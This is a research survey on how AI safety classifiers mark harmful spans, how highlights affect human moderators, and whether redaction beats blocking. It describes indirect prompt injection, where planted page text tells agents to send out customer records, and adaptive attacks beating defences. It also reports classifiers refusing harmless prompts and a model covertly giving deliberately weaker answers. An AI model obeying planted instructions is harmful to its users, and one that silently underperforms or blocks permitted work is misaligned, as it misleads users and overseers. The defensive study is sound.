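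Na's other evidence is harder to dismiss. A simple classifier learned to predict the verdict from the guard's internal activity at the moment of decision. When applied near the start of the reasoning, it gave nearly the same answer. The same base model also had an average F1 of 81.4 percent whether it was trained with or without written reasoning. A stronger test would replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict and see whether the guard followed it.

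Some guards now write their reasons only after deciding. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-GUARD, a faster successor to ARBITER that works through the two cases in its internal activity. A second component turns that activity into readable text on request, and the text never affects the decision. The researchers trained this component to reproduce ARBITER's arguments and report that its text is very similar to them in meaning. The similarity shows that the component imitates ARBITER well, but it doesn't establish why LR-GUARD made a particular decision.

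Image guards have the same problem. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) examined only explanations that described the picture correctly, and still found correct "harmful" verdicts with wrong reasons, such as an invented harmful intent.

Some evidence is positive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to predict how another language model would behave, with and without that model's explanations of its answers. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The study tested general language models, not guards. Its result is compatible with Na's, because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well without having produced the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether existing faithfulness tests suit such explanations at all. Written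 reasons may help an operator predict what a guard will flag next, but they are a poor basis for deciding why it flagged a particular message.

### Verdicts computed only from the spans

The link between span and verdict is certain if the software computes the verdict only from the spans. The GLiNER model trained on REMEDy works this way, using the any-span rule. DeYoung and colleagues tested a related design in which one model selects passages and a second classifies the text from those passages alone. They call such systems "inherently faithful" because anyone can see exactly which text the second model used.

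The selected passages may still look odd to a person. On film reviews, the most accurate of these two-part systems had a classification F1 of 92.0 percent, but the words it selected had a token F1 of only 32.2 percent against the words people had marked.

Leaving out the rest of the text can also lower accuracy. Classifiers that read the whole text scored 97.0 percent on the same reviews. On a task of judging how two sentences relate, they scored 96.0 percent, against 91.7 for the best two-part system. Using only selected sentences did not lower accuracy on fact-checking, where it scored 87.7 percent, against 87.0 for the whole text. The models are all old and differ in other ways too, but it makes sense that context matters less when one sentence is enough to answer the question.

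In safety classification, the right verdict often depends on context. The shop message and "My new partner wants to read my ex's email without her knowing. How do I warn her?" both contain the words "read my ex's email without her knowing". If the selecting model passes on only those words, the second model receives the same input for both messages and has to give them the same verdict.

A span detector like GLiNER avoids this because it reads the whole message and can leave the warning unmarked. But the marked span doesn't explain why the detector decided the text was harmful. The detector might mark "idiot" partly because "finna" came before it, and the reviewer would again see only the insult. The design does help reviewers recognize false alarms. To flag "We finna eat", the detector would have to mark at least one of those three words, and a reviewer could see that none of them is harmful.

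## What highlighted spans do for human reviewers

A reviewer who sees a word marked in "We finna eat" can tell that the flag is wrong, but only by stopping to think. A busy reviewer might read only the marked words, or agree with the classifier without reading the post at all. Researchers have measured how quickly and accurately people judge texts with and without marks. Three of these experiments concern social media moderation, one concerns replies written by an AI model, and the others concern tasks such as fact-checking and reviewing court papers.

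### Tags that add up to a verdict

In *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) argue that a classifier can't reliably learn a moderation policy from labelled examples alone. It might learn that "Immigrants are parasites" breaks the rules and "I love artists" doesn't, but still have no way to tell whether "Artists are parasites" is allowed. Many hate speech policies allow it because they protect people based on characteristics such as race, religion and immigration status, but not profession.

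The three researchers therefore divided a policy into intents, which are kinds of violation, and slots, which are the parts each violation must have. The dehumanisation intent, for example, needs a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. In "Immigrants are parasites", "Immigrants" is both the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" is the comparison. "Artists are parasites" has a target and a comparison but no protected characteristic, so it isn't a violation. Another tag, for negative stance, cancels a violation when the writer rejects the insult, as in "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty".

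A fixed rule turns these tags into a verdict. It is stricter than the any-span rule because one marked span is not enough. For the resulting dataset, PLEAD, paid online workers marked spans in 3,535 posts. The posts are hard to classify because people originally wrote them to fool a hate speech classifier.

### Professional moderators at Snapchat

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested PLEAD's tags with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 different posts: 800 with no help, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the tagged spans in colour. The policy rule gives a reviewer roughly the same information as a verdict with a category. The researchers rotated the batches so that no setting had easier posts.

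Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Highlighted spans cut that by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent, while the policy text saved no time. Over 800 posts, or about four hours' work, the spans would save about 18 minutes.

| | Policy text | Tagged spans |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | 0.02 seconds slower (not significant) | 1.34 seconds faster |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
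| Moderators who became significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Moderators who used the help consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Moderators who preferred this setting | 8% | 84% |

Three moderators (12 percent) were slower with the spans, and all three had the spans in their first batch. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts were unlike the ones they usually review, so these three may have needed time to get used to the posts.

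Unlike the policy text, the spans showed where the problem was and named each part of it in a word or two instead of a paragraph. The researchers did not test unlabelled highlights, so the experiment can't show how much of the saving came from marking the position and how much from the short labels.

The spans came from PLEAD's human annotators rather than a classifier. The best model at the time had an F1 of only 53 percent on these tags, and the researchers feared that so many errors would hide the effect of good explanations. The moderators therefore saw better spans than any available model could produce. Because people marked the spans, the experiment tested spans that look right to people and did not test spans that show how a classifier decided.

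Producing such tags automatically is hard partly because models learn them together with the text that surrounds them. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on PLEAD to find threats. Its F1 was 73.8 percent on PLEAD's test posts but only 56.6 percent on synthetic posts that paired each expression equally often with every target. When trained on the synthetic posts, the same model scored 76.1 percent on them and 73.0 percent on PLEAD, so much of the weakness came from the training data.

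To make the Snapchat experiment more realistic, the researchers put errors into the tags on a fifth of the posts. Half of these were harmless posts with tags that made them look like violations. In one, the writer quotes an insult to women and answers "Shut up", and the researchers deleted the tag showing that the writer disagreed. The other half broke the policy but had wrong tags.

Moderators' accuracy did not change significantly with the spans, either overall or on the posts with errors. The overall result is weak evidence because 90 percent of the posts broke the policy, so a moderator who always answered "violation" would have scored 90 percent. Without help, individual moderators scored between 73 and 92 percent. The result for harmless posts is more reassuring, since a moderator who trusted the false tags would have got those posts wrong. But each moderator judged only 80 of them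 in each setting, so a small harmful effect could have gone unnoticed.

In the survey afterwards, moderators complained about the wrong tags and said they sometimes still had to read the whole post for context. Reading the whole post limits how much time a highlight can save, but it may also be why the wrong tags did so little damage.

### Intent highlights and crowdworkers

Highlights had almost the opposite effect in a larger group with less experience. For *Hate Explained* (2025), Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues recruited 100 people through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, and asked each to judge about 63 posts for hate speech. Some posts had intent highlights, which mark words as, for example, a threat or a derogatory remark. Some had group highlights, which mark neutral names and slurs for social groups. Others had a score from a classifier. For comparison, the researchers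 also tested random highlights and random scores.

| What people saw with the post | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 27.0 |
| Intent highlights | 79% | 33.3 |
| Random highlights in place of intents | 66% | 38.3 |
| Group highlights | 68% | 34.1 |
| Random highlights in place of groups | 64% | 39.5 |
| Classifier's score | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random score | 67% | 33.7 |

Showing reviewers intent highlights raised accuracy by 12 points, while showing them the classifier's whole-text score raised it by 4. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two formats. People also rated the intent highlights more useful than random ones, at 3.8 against 2.7 out of 5. They could not tell the real scores from random ones, and rated both almost the same for how certain the model seemed.

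But an intent highlight also labels the passage it marks. A label such as "threat" makes the answer nearly obvious, which may explain some of the gain. The participants weren't just copying the classifier, since they were right more often than its 70 percent, and it used the intent tags too. Group highlights barely helped, even though a marked slur is also a hint that a post is hateful.

A model made the highlights. GPT-4o tagged the training posts, and the researchers trained a smaller model on its tags. Five senior moderators then chose the posts for the study from the tagged dataset, keeping those on which at least four agreed. This may have removed posts with poor tags, in which case highlights would help less on ordinary traffic than they did in the study.

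The tags also helped classifiers. When Carvallo and colleagues inserted intent tags into the text, a classifier trained on one hate speech dataset and tested on another scored 3.5 to 10.5 F1 points higher than the next-best method.

### Why the two groups differed on speed

Snapchat's moderators became slightly faster with spans, while the crowdworkers took six seconds longer. Experience most likely explains the difference. A professional who knows the policy by heart can use a highlight to confirm a judgement, but someone new to the task has to work out what the label means and whether it is right. The crowdworkers also started at 67 percent, so they had more room to improve.

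The professionals also had more practice with the highlights. They judged 800 posts in each setting, and the researchers discarded the first 20 to allow for time to adjust to the new screen. The crowdworkers judged about 63 posts in all. If it takes a few dozen posts to get used to highlights, much of the second experiment's data came from people who were still adjusting.

Some of the extra time may have gone into rating the highlights rather than judging the posts, because Carvallo and colleagues asked people how helpful the highlights were on each post that had them. People gave a rating on posts with scores as well, and those posts also took longer than posts with no help, even when the scores were random. The researchers report time per decision but don't separate time spent rating from time spent judging.

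The quality of the spans also matters. The crowdworkers were five seconds faster with intent highlights than with random ones. Snapchat's moderators worked with spans marked by humans, most of them correct. A company that used a model's spans instead could lose the 1.34-second saving, which is small enough that even a few slow decisions about wrong marks would cancel it.

### Explanations in words

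A written explanation can state what a post implies, while a highlight can only mark the words in the post. For example, the explanation for "Did your carer type that for you?" could be that the writer is mocking the reader as disabled.

In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of this kind with 454 crowdworkers, who each judged the same 30 posts. Ten posts were easy to judge, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. One group of workers saw only the posts, and a second also saw the name of the group that each post might target. A third saw the posts with short explanations written by the researchers, and a fourth saw them with short explanations written by GPT-3.5.

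The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on the harmless ones. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts. With either kind of explanation, people took four to five seconds longer than the median of 10.6 seconds for the post alone. Reading time doesn't fully explain the delay, because the name of the target group, only a word or two long, also added about four seconds. The name did not improve accuracy, and highlighting the group was about as unhelpful to Carvallo and colleagues' participants.

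GPT-3.5's explanations helped less because they were often wrong. Only six of its ten explanations for the subtly toxic posts were correct. One explanation described a toxic statement as harmless, and only 39.8 percent of the people who saw it judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who saw no explanation.

These results don't show whether sentences are better than spans. Zhang and colleagues chose posts that needed explaining, and they did not test highlights on them. The 7.2-point gain is smaller than the 12 points from intent highlights, but the posts and participants were different. The Snapchat researchers suggest adding sentences to the spans for complex posts, and expect this to make moderators more accurate but not faster.

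### When the machine is wrong

Reviewers misled by the BiasX explanation over-relied on it, meaning they accepted a machine's output when it was wrong. Highlights can also cause over-reliance, though the clearest evidence comes from people checking a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions, not from moderation.

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat each question with tags around its key facts, then write an answer with matching tags wherever it used those facts. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers, with at most two minutes for each. The answers came from a pool of 120, half of which were wrong. Some students saw the tagged words highlighted in colour, and others saw the same answers without highlights.

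The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. Students recognised 84.5 percent of right answers with highlights and 78.8 percent without. But they caught only 54.8 percent of wrong answers with highlights, compared with 72.2 percent without. The highlights showed that an answer used the facts in the question, and many students apparently took this to mean it was correct.

Whether highlights help overall therefore depends on how often the machine is right. If c is the share of right answers, the students' accuracy is higher with highlights when

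84.5c + 54.8(1 − c) > 78.8c + 72.2(1 − c)

which means that c must be above about 75 percent. Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to help on real datasets, because language models are usually right more often than that.

A safety classifier's flags may often be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 70 percent of the flags were correct, and the students' results would imply a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy at that rate. If only 7 percent of the flags were correct, as can happen when harm is rare, accuracy would fall from about 73 to 57 percent. Professional moderators checking posts may well behave differently from students checking arithmetic, and Snapchat's moderators showed no such loss. But their experiment had few false alarms, and over-reliance would do the most damage in a review queue with many.

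### Evidence without a judgement

Reviewers may rely less on an AI assistant that shows them what to read without telling them what to conclude. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached its own judgement. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output.

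The comparison covers 280 sentences that the assistant was unsure about, of which it judged 60.5 percent correctly. Some people saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations, but not its judgement. When that judgement was right, they did better than people without help (79.3 against 71.3 percent). When it was wrong, the two groups did about equally well (64.0 against 61.5 percent, a difference that could be chance).

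People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and judgement were about 85 percent accurate when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so the help had no reliable benefit overall. People also over-relied on the assistant when they saw only its judgement and a confidence score, which is a problem for the common practice of giving reviewers a verdict with a score.

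The benefit did not last. By a later round of the experiment, the participants had practised, and those without help averaged 82.7 percent accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1 percent. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, with its judgement and confidence score, now made people less accurate. The moderation experiments covered a limited number of posts, so they can't show whether highlights would keep helping someone who reviews flags every day.

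The quotations also differ from a guard's highlights because they came from web pages and gave people new information, whereas a highlight marks words the reviewer already has. A span labelled INTRUSION is also a judgement. A closer equivalent would be to mark the passage without a label and show the classifier's verdict only after the reviewer has answered. None of the three moderation experiments tried this.

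Other forms of help have a similar weakness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people a model's two most likely answers to hard questions, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, but mainly on questions the model had got right. The improvement was not significant where the model was wrong.

### Finding a passage in a long file

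All the posts in the moderation experiments were short, so a highlight could save people only a few seconds of reading. Court files are a better test of whether marks help people search. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) covers debt cases that a court decides without hearing from the debtor, usually because the debtor never responded. Someone has to check that the documents in each case, about 55 pages, meet a list of legal requirements.

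Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that reports whether each requirement is met and quotes the evidence. It extracts quotations, looks for them in the original file, then bases its recommendation on the ones it finds. The reviewer can open the page with the quoted words highlighted. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9 percent less time. The gains were largest when students had to search through many pages for a fact. For the date of the last payment, accuracy rose from 78 to 88 percent and the time fell by a third. For a check that mostly involved comparing the amounts in two documents, accuracy rose only from 90 to 91 percent.

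Students with the assistant relied on it somewhat too much. They caught most of its mistakes, but students without it tended to get more of those items right. The gain from its correct recommendations outweighed this loss. That fits the calculation from Nguyen and colleagues' results, because the assistant was right 87 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the requirement. In Jain and colleagues' harder set, where the machine was right only 60.5 percent of the time, showing its judgement did not help.

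The assistant gave a recommendation, an explanation and quotations together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the highlighting. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues that tested highlights. In it, 206 law students read legal complaints about 30 percent faster when AI had highlighted the text, with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

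These results suggest that spans would save more time on a long chatbot transcript than on a social media post. But people reading the court files were looking for a stated fact, such as a date. A harmful purpose spread over many messages would be harder to quote and harder for a reviewer to check from the quotation alone.

### Replies and prompts in AI conversations

In the experiment closest to a safety classifier's work, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026, *COMPLLLM*) asked 232 people whether the final reply in each of 28 conversations with a language model was toxic. The participants also saw how one demographic group of earlier annotators had labelled the conversation. The correct answer was the majority view of all the annotators.

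Each person judged seven conversations in each of four settings. In one, an AI assistant named a pattern in the reply, such as promoting violence, quoted a short excerpt and explained the pattern in a sentence. People were right 60.9 percent of the time with this help and 49.8 percent without any. They were right 48.2 percent of the time when they saw only a "toxic" or "not toxic" label from another AI model, and 48.0 percent when they saw a list of features from a different system.

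The bare label did not help, which matches the moderation results, in which policy text saved no time and a classifier's score added little accuracy. But the excerpt came with a name and an explanation, so it may not have been what helped. The assistant also differed from a guard, which marks whatever it classifies as harmful. Guo and colleagues had trained the assistant to point out information that the earlier annotators' label had missed.

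The low scores are also odd, because the earlier annotators' label matched the majority about 85 percent of the time across the test data. People who copied it should have scored far above 50 percent on typical conversations. Either the conversations in the experiment were unusually difficult, or people often rejected a correct label. The help could be worth less to reviewers who are more accurate to begin with.

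None of these experiments had people review prompts sent to an AI model, and results from social media may not carry over to prompts. The seven annotators who rated REMEDy's spans did read malicious prompts, but only to judge the spans, and nobody measured whether the spans helped them classify the prompts faster or more accurately. In the example of the woman who wants a threat translated, a highlight would take the reviewer straight to the threat, but the reviewer would still have to find out who wrote it.

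## Removing a span or refusing the whole request

When no reviewer checks a flag before the user gets an answer, the software has to act on the classifier's report. If the report contains only a verdict, the software has to treat the whole message the same way. A marked span allows redaction, which means removing or masking that part and letting the rest through.

### Six possible actions

The table applies each action on its own to the shop message.

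| Action | What the classifier has to report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Verdict | The customer gets no refund and no explanation |
| Refuse with a reason | Verdict with a category | The customer gets no refund, but learns that the shop won't help with hacking |
| Send to a weaker model | Verdict | A less capable model answers the whole message |
| Ask for a rewrite | Verdict, ideally with a span | The customer can send the refund request again by itself |
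| Mask a span | Labelled span | The chatbot reads "My card number is [ACCOUNT], please refund it", then the question about the ex |
| Delete a span and continue | Labelled span | The chatbot reads the refund request, then "Also, how do I ?" |

The best response combines masking, helping and refusing. The software masks the card number before the message reaches the logs or the main model, and keeps the real number where only the payment system can use it. The chatbot then processes the refund and declines to help with the email account. Replacing the number with a placeholder works better than deleting it, because "My card number is , please refund it" looks as if the customer left the number out, and the chatbot might ask for it again.

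The software needs a span to mask the card number, but not to decline the question. It can pass the masked message to the main model with an instruction not to help anyone get into another person's account, and leave the model to separate the two requests. This only works if the model follows the instruction. If the software deletes the whole second sentence instead, the question never reaches the main model, but the customer won't know why the chatbot ignored it unless the software adds a notice.

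Removing the harmful part of a message and answering the rest is safe only if the answer doesn't help with the part that was removed. If a customer asks for a refund and also asks how to get into an ex's email, software can safely answer the refund question alone. But suppose someone asks a hardware shop's chatbot, "Which of your ladders reaches a second floor? And how do I open my neighbour's window while she's away?" Deleting the second question and answering the first would still help with the break-in.

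### Personal data

Software can usually mask personal data without changing what the user is asking for. The hard part is finding all of it. If a detector finds a share r of identifiers and its errors are independent, a text with n identifiers leaks at least one of them with probability

1 − rⁿ

| Recall per identifier | Texts with 10 identifiers that leak | Texts with 50 identifiers that leak |
|---|---|---|
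| 95% | 40% | 92% |
| 98% | 18% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% |

A recall of 98 percent would be excellent for a classifier of harmful requests, but here the missed spans expose someone in nearly one text in five.

Real errors tend to cluster. A detector that doesn't recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears. In the extreme case, the detector finds either all ten identifiers in a text or none. With 98 percent recall, only 2 percent of texts would then leak any identifiers, but each of those would leak all ten.

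It can be hard to tell from published scores how much personal information a system would leak. GLiNER Guard's full system reaches a best F1 of 75.7 percent for names, but F1 combines recall with precision, and this score requires exact boundaries. Software that masks a street and a city as two separate spans hides the address as well as one long span would, but both spans would count as errors under the strict matching rule of Minko and colleagues. An operator needs to know what share of identifiers remains readable after masking.

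For the same reason, a redaction system can tolerate more false alarms than a system that blocks. The user loses a little meaning when a word is wrongly masked, but gets no answer at all when a message is wrongly blocked. False alarms become a serious problem for redaction when the masks cover information the task needs. If the shop's software masked every long number, it would hide the order number along with the card number, and the chatbot couldn't find the order.

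Masking every name and number in a text may not hide who it is about. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) built *The Text Anonymization Benchmark* from 1,268 cases of the European Court of Human Rights to test for this. Their annotators distinguished direct identifiers, such as a full name, from quasi-identifiers, such as a date, a place or an occupation, which identify a person only in combination. The benchmark treats a name as protected only if the software masks every mention of it, because one visible mention is enough to reveal it.

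Quasi-identifiers are hard for a span detector to catch because they often look like ordinary description. "I'm the only vet on the island and my parcel never came" contains no name, number or address, but anyone who knows which island the shop delivered to can find the writer.

Language models are good at using such clues. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had models guess personal attributes, including location, income and sex, from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time. In one example, the writer mentions waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. They also found that existing anonymisation tools did not prevent such inferences. Models have become much more capable since then, so they can probably infer more now from the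 context that remains after a span is removed.

Redaction is enough for a shop that only wants to keep card numbers out of its logs. A hospital that wants to publish its patients' messages would also have to remove or generalise much of each patient's story, for example by changing "the only vet on the island" to "someone who works with animals".

### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

An AI agent reads web pages, emails and documents while it works for a user. Someone who controls one of those texts can plant instructions in it for the agent to follow, which is called indirect prompt injection. Suppose a shop's agent looks up delivery times on a supplier's page, and the page also tells AI systems to send customer records to an outside address. If the software refuses the whole task, the attacker has still stopped the user's work, but if it removes only the planted text, the agent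 can read the delivery times and finish the task.

*PISanitizer* (2025), which removes planted tokens from long texts before the main model reads them, says a good defence should remove the planted instruction, run quickly compared with the main model, and leave the user's task intact. A company can run such a filter inside its product, and a person can run one on a downloaded document before asking a model to summarise it.

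Finding the right boundaries is difficult because planted text may be unmarked and can appear anywhere. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) starts from one suspicious sentence, adds suspicious neighbours until it has a continuous span, and removes that span. In its example, an AI system checks emails for spam, and the filter should cut out an instruction to the AI and keep the rest of the email for the spam check. Removing the instruction without a trace could deprive the spam check of useful evidence, since an email that contains instructions to an AI is probably dishonest. The filter should at least report to the spam checker that it removed something.

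A filter can also run just before the agent acts. *CausalArmor* (2026) looks for the passages that caused a proposed action and has a language model clean only those. The cleaning model receives the user's request and a description of the tool that the agent proposes to use, which helps it separate the planted instruction from facts that the agent needs. This defence requires faithful spans in the sense used earlier, because it has to remove the text that caused the action, and a passage that merely looks suspicious may not be that text.

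Cleaning the page may not be enough if the agent has already written a plan based on the planted instruction, because the agent could repeat the harmful action from that plan. *CausalArmor* therefore also masks the agent's earlier reasoning and makes it plan again from the user's request and the cleaned text.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) removes planted text with fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules replace text addressed to the agent about its task, instructions to make a particular tool call, and claims that a payee's account has changed. A separate safeguard blocks the harmful effect even if the agent has read the planted text, but removal is still useful because the agent may otherwise keep working for the attacker and neglect the user's task.

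Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but they can remove honest text. Suppliers sometimes change banks, and the rule on payees would hide a genuine notice as well as a fraudulent one. When *SPILLWAY* finds a clause addressed to the agent, it removes that clause and everything after it in the tool's output. If a tool returns twenty product reviews as one block and someone has planted a clause in the second, the agent loses the eighteen reviews that follow. One of the rules looks for the template that a benchmark uses for its planted instructions, so a good result on that benchmark would be weak evidence that the rules catch attacks written in another form.

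A test of these defences has to measure both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task, since a filter that deleted every page would stop all attacks. PromptArmor, which Shi, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses an ordinary language model to find and remove planted instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email and making payments, PromptArmor with models such as GPT-4.1 missed fewer than 1 percent of the planted instructions and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of clean texts. Fewer than 1 percent of attacks succeeded.

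A defence with a low attack success rate on a benchmark may still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. An operator would be wise to treat removal as a way to keep the agent working, and to limit the agent's permissions separately.

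### Harmful requests

Planted instructions and card numbers are incidental to the user's request. But in a harmful request, the offending words usually state what the user wants, so deleting them seldom leaves anything worth answering.

The question about the ex shows three ways deletion can go wrong. If the software deletes only "without her knowing", the chatbot receives "how do I read my ex's email", which still conveys the intent. If it deletes the full INTRUSION span, the remaining text, "Also, how do I ?", is meaningless. If it deletes only "my ex's" and "without her knowing", the chatbot receives "how do I read email" and answers a question the user didn't ask.

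The main model may also infer the removed text from context. If the customer wrote in an earlier message that the ex had changed her password, a capable model could easily infer what "how do I [removed]?" referred to. To prevent this, the software would have to remove such clues from the whole conversation, and they may be as hard to mark as the quasi-identifiers in the message from the vet.

In ARBITER's deletion test, researchers removed every phrase that the guard had quoted as evidence. On one dataset, the guard still leaned slightly towards "unsafe", so the harmful intent may have survived in many of those prompts. Where the probability of "unsafe" fell much further, the deletions had quite possibly removed most of the question too. The researchers didn't pass the shortened prompts to a chatbot, so the test doesn't directly measure how useful or harmful the answers would have been.

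Some requests have no offending words to delete. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of dual-use research, which can serve medicine or weapons. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A researcher and an attacker could therefore send the same sentence, and marking a span in it would not show which of them sent it.

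Removing a harmful span works when the span is incidental to the request. If a shop asks for a summary of 200 customer reviews and one contains a slur, the software can remove the slur and the summary loses nothing. But if a woman wants a threat translated, removing the threat would remove the only thing she asked about.

### What one commercial product can mask

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, makes the same distinction in Bedrock Guardrails, its service for filtering what goes into and out of AI models. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions. "Block" replaces the content with a preset message, "mask" replaces the marked words with a tag such as {NAME}, and "detect" only records what the filter found. Masking is available only for sensitive information, not for the harmful-content categories listed in AWS's *Create your guardrail*.

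| Content | Block | Mask | Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information, such as names and email addresses | yes | yes | yes |
| Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | yes | no | yes |
| Prompt attacks | yes | no | yes |

The filters' output fits these options. AWS's example of a content filter record shows that the filter detected violence with low confidence and that the operator had set its strength to high. The record doesn't show where the violent content starts or ends, so software would have nothing to mask. At high strength, the filter blocks content even when its confidence is low, which is why AWS recommends trying "detect" before turning on blocking.

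For personal data, the choice between blocking and masking depends on the application. AWS suggests blocking for a service that answers general questions from public documents, where personal data is rarely needed. It suggests masking for summaries of conversations between customers and service staff, which would be impossible to produce if any text containing a name were blocked. Masking has covered both prompts and responses since April 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025).

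A shop that used these settings could mask the card number, but if the misconduct filter flagged the question about the ex, it would block the whole message, including the refund request. To still process the refund request, the shop's own software would have to split the message and send each sentence through the filter separately, so the filter would check each sentence without the context of the others.

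The table also shows a gap between research and this product. *PISanitizer* and similar defences remove planted instructions and keep the surrounding text, while Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks can only block or report them. Blocking is reasonable when a user types the attack, but when the attack is one sentence in a long document that the user needs, blocking withholds the rest of the document too.

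### Sending the request to a weaker model

A false alarm does less damage if the user still gets an answer. Anthropic has relied on this since it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tells the user about the switch. At launch, it admitted that the classifiers would catch harmless requests, and said that a switch occurred in under 5 percent of sessions on average.

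Sending requests to a weaker model requires only a verdict, but it helps only when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. Opus 4.8 can explain how a virus spreads without giving an expert much help with a weapon. But for the question about the ex, even a small model could suggest guessing her password, so the shop should decline that question whichever model receives it.

The 5 percent figure includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never mention viruses or exploits. Biologists were refused far more often, because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

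Complaints began at once. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report in which the user had typed only "hello!", and quotes an immunologist who found that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security specialist Matt Suiche complains that asking for secure code got him a weaker model, and that the filter "seems to be keyword based". Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". These anecdotes can't establish an error rate, but they suggest that whole-text classifiers can still react to single words, as GLiGuard did on XSTest.

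Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to add detailed exceptions for harmless uses, then retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Professional work on viruses, toxins and drug design still goes to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September. It also quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, whose customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5.

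The September release also provided a rare measure of how much false alarms lower a model's scores. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any gap between their scores comes from the safeguards. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic's own table shows a loss of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The weaker model that takes over after a switch can also be easier to attack. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests was on that model.

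Users also need to know which model has answered. For requests about building advanced AI models, Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated this would affect roughly 0.03 percent of traffic, but researchers protested, and by the day after launch the company had decided to make the limits visible. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic called its choice to hide the limits "the wrong tradeoff". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside professional testers also couldn't readily tell which model they were getting, and shows that requests from one benchmark, ProgramBench, triggered a switch to another model every time.

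When a flagged message switches a conversation to a weaker model, the conversation stays on that model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Changing back may trigger another switch because the flagged message is still there, but editing that message often helps avoid this. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

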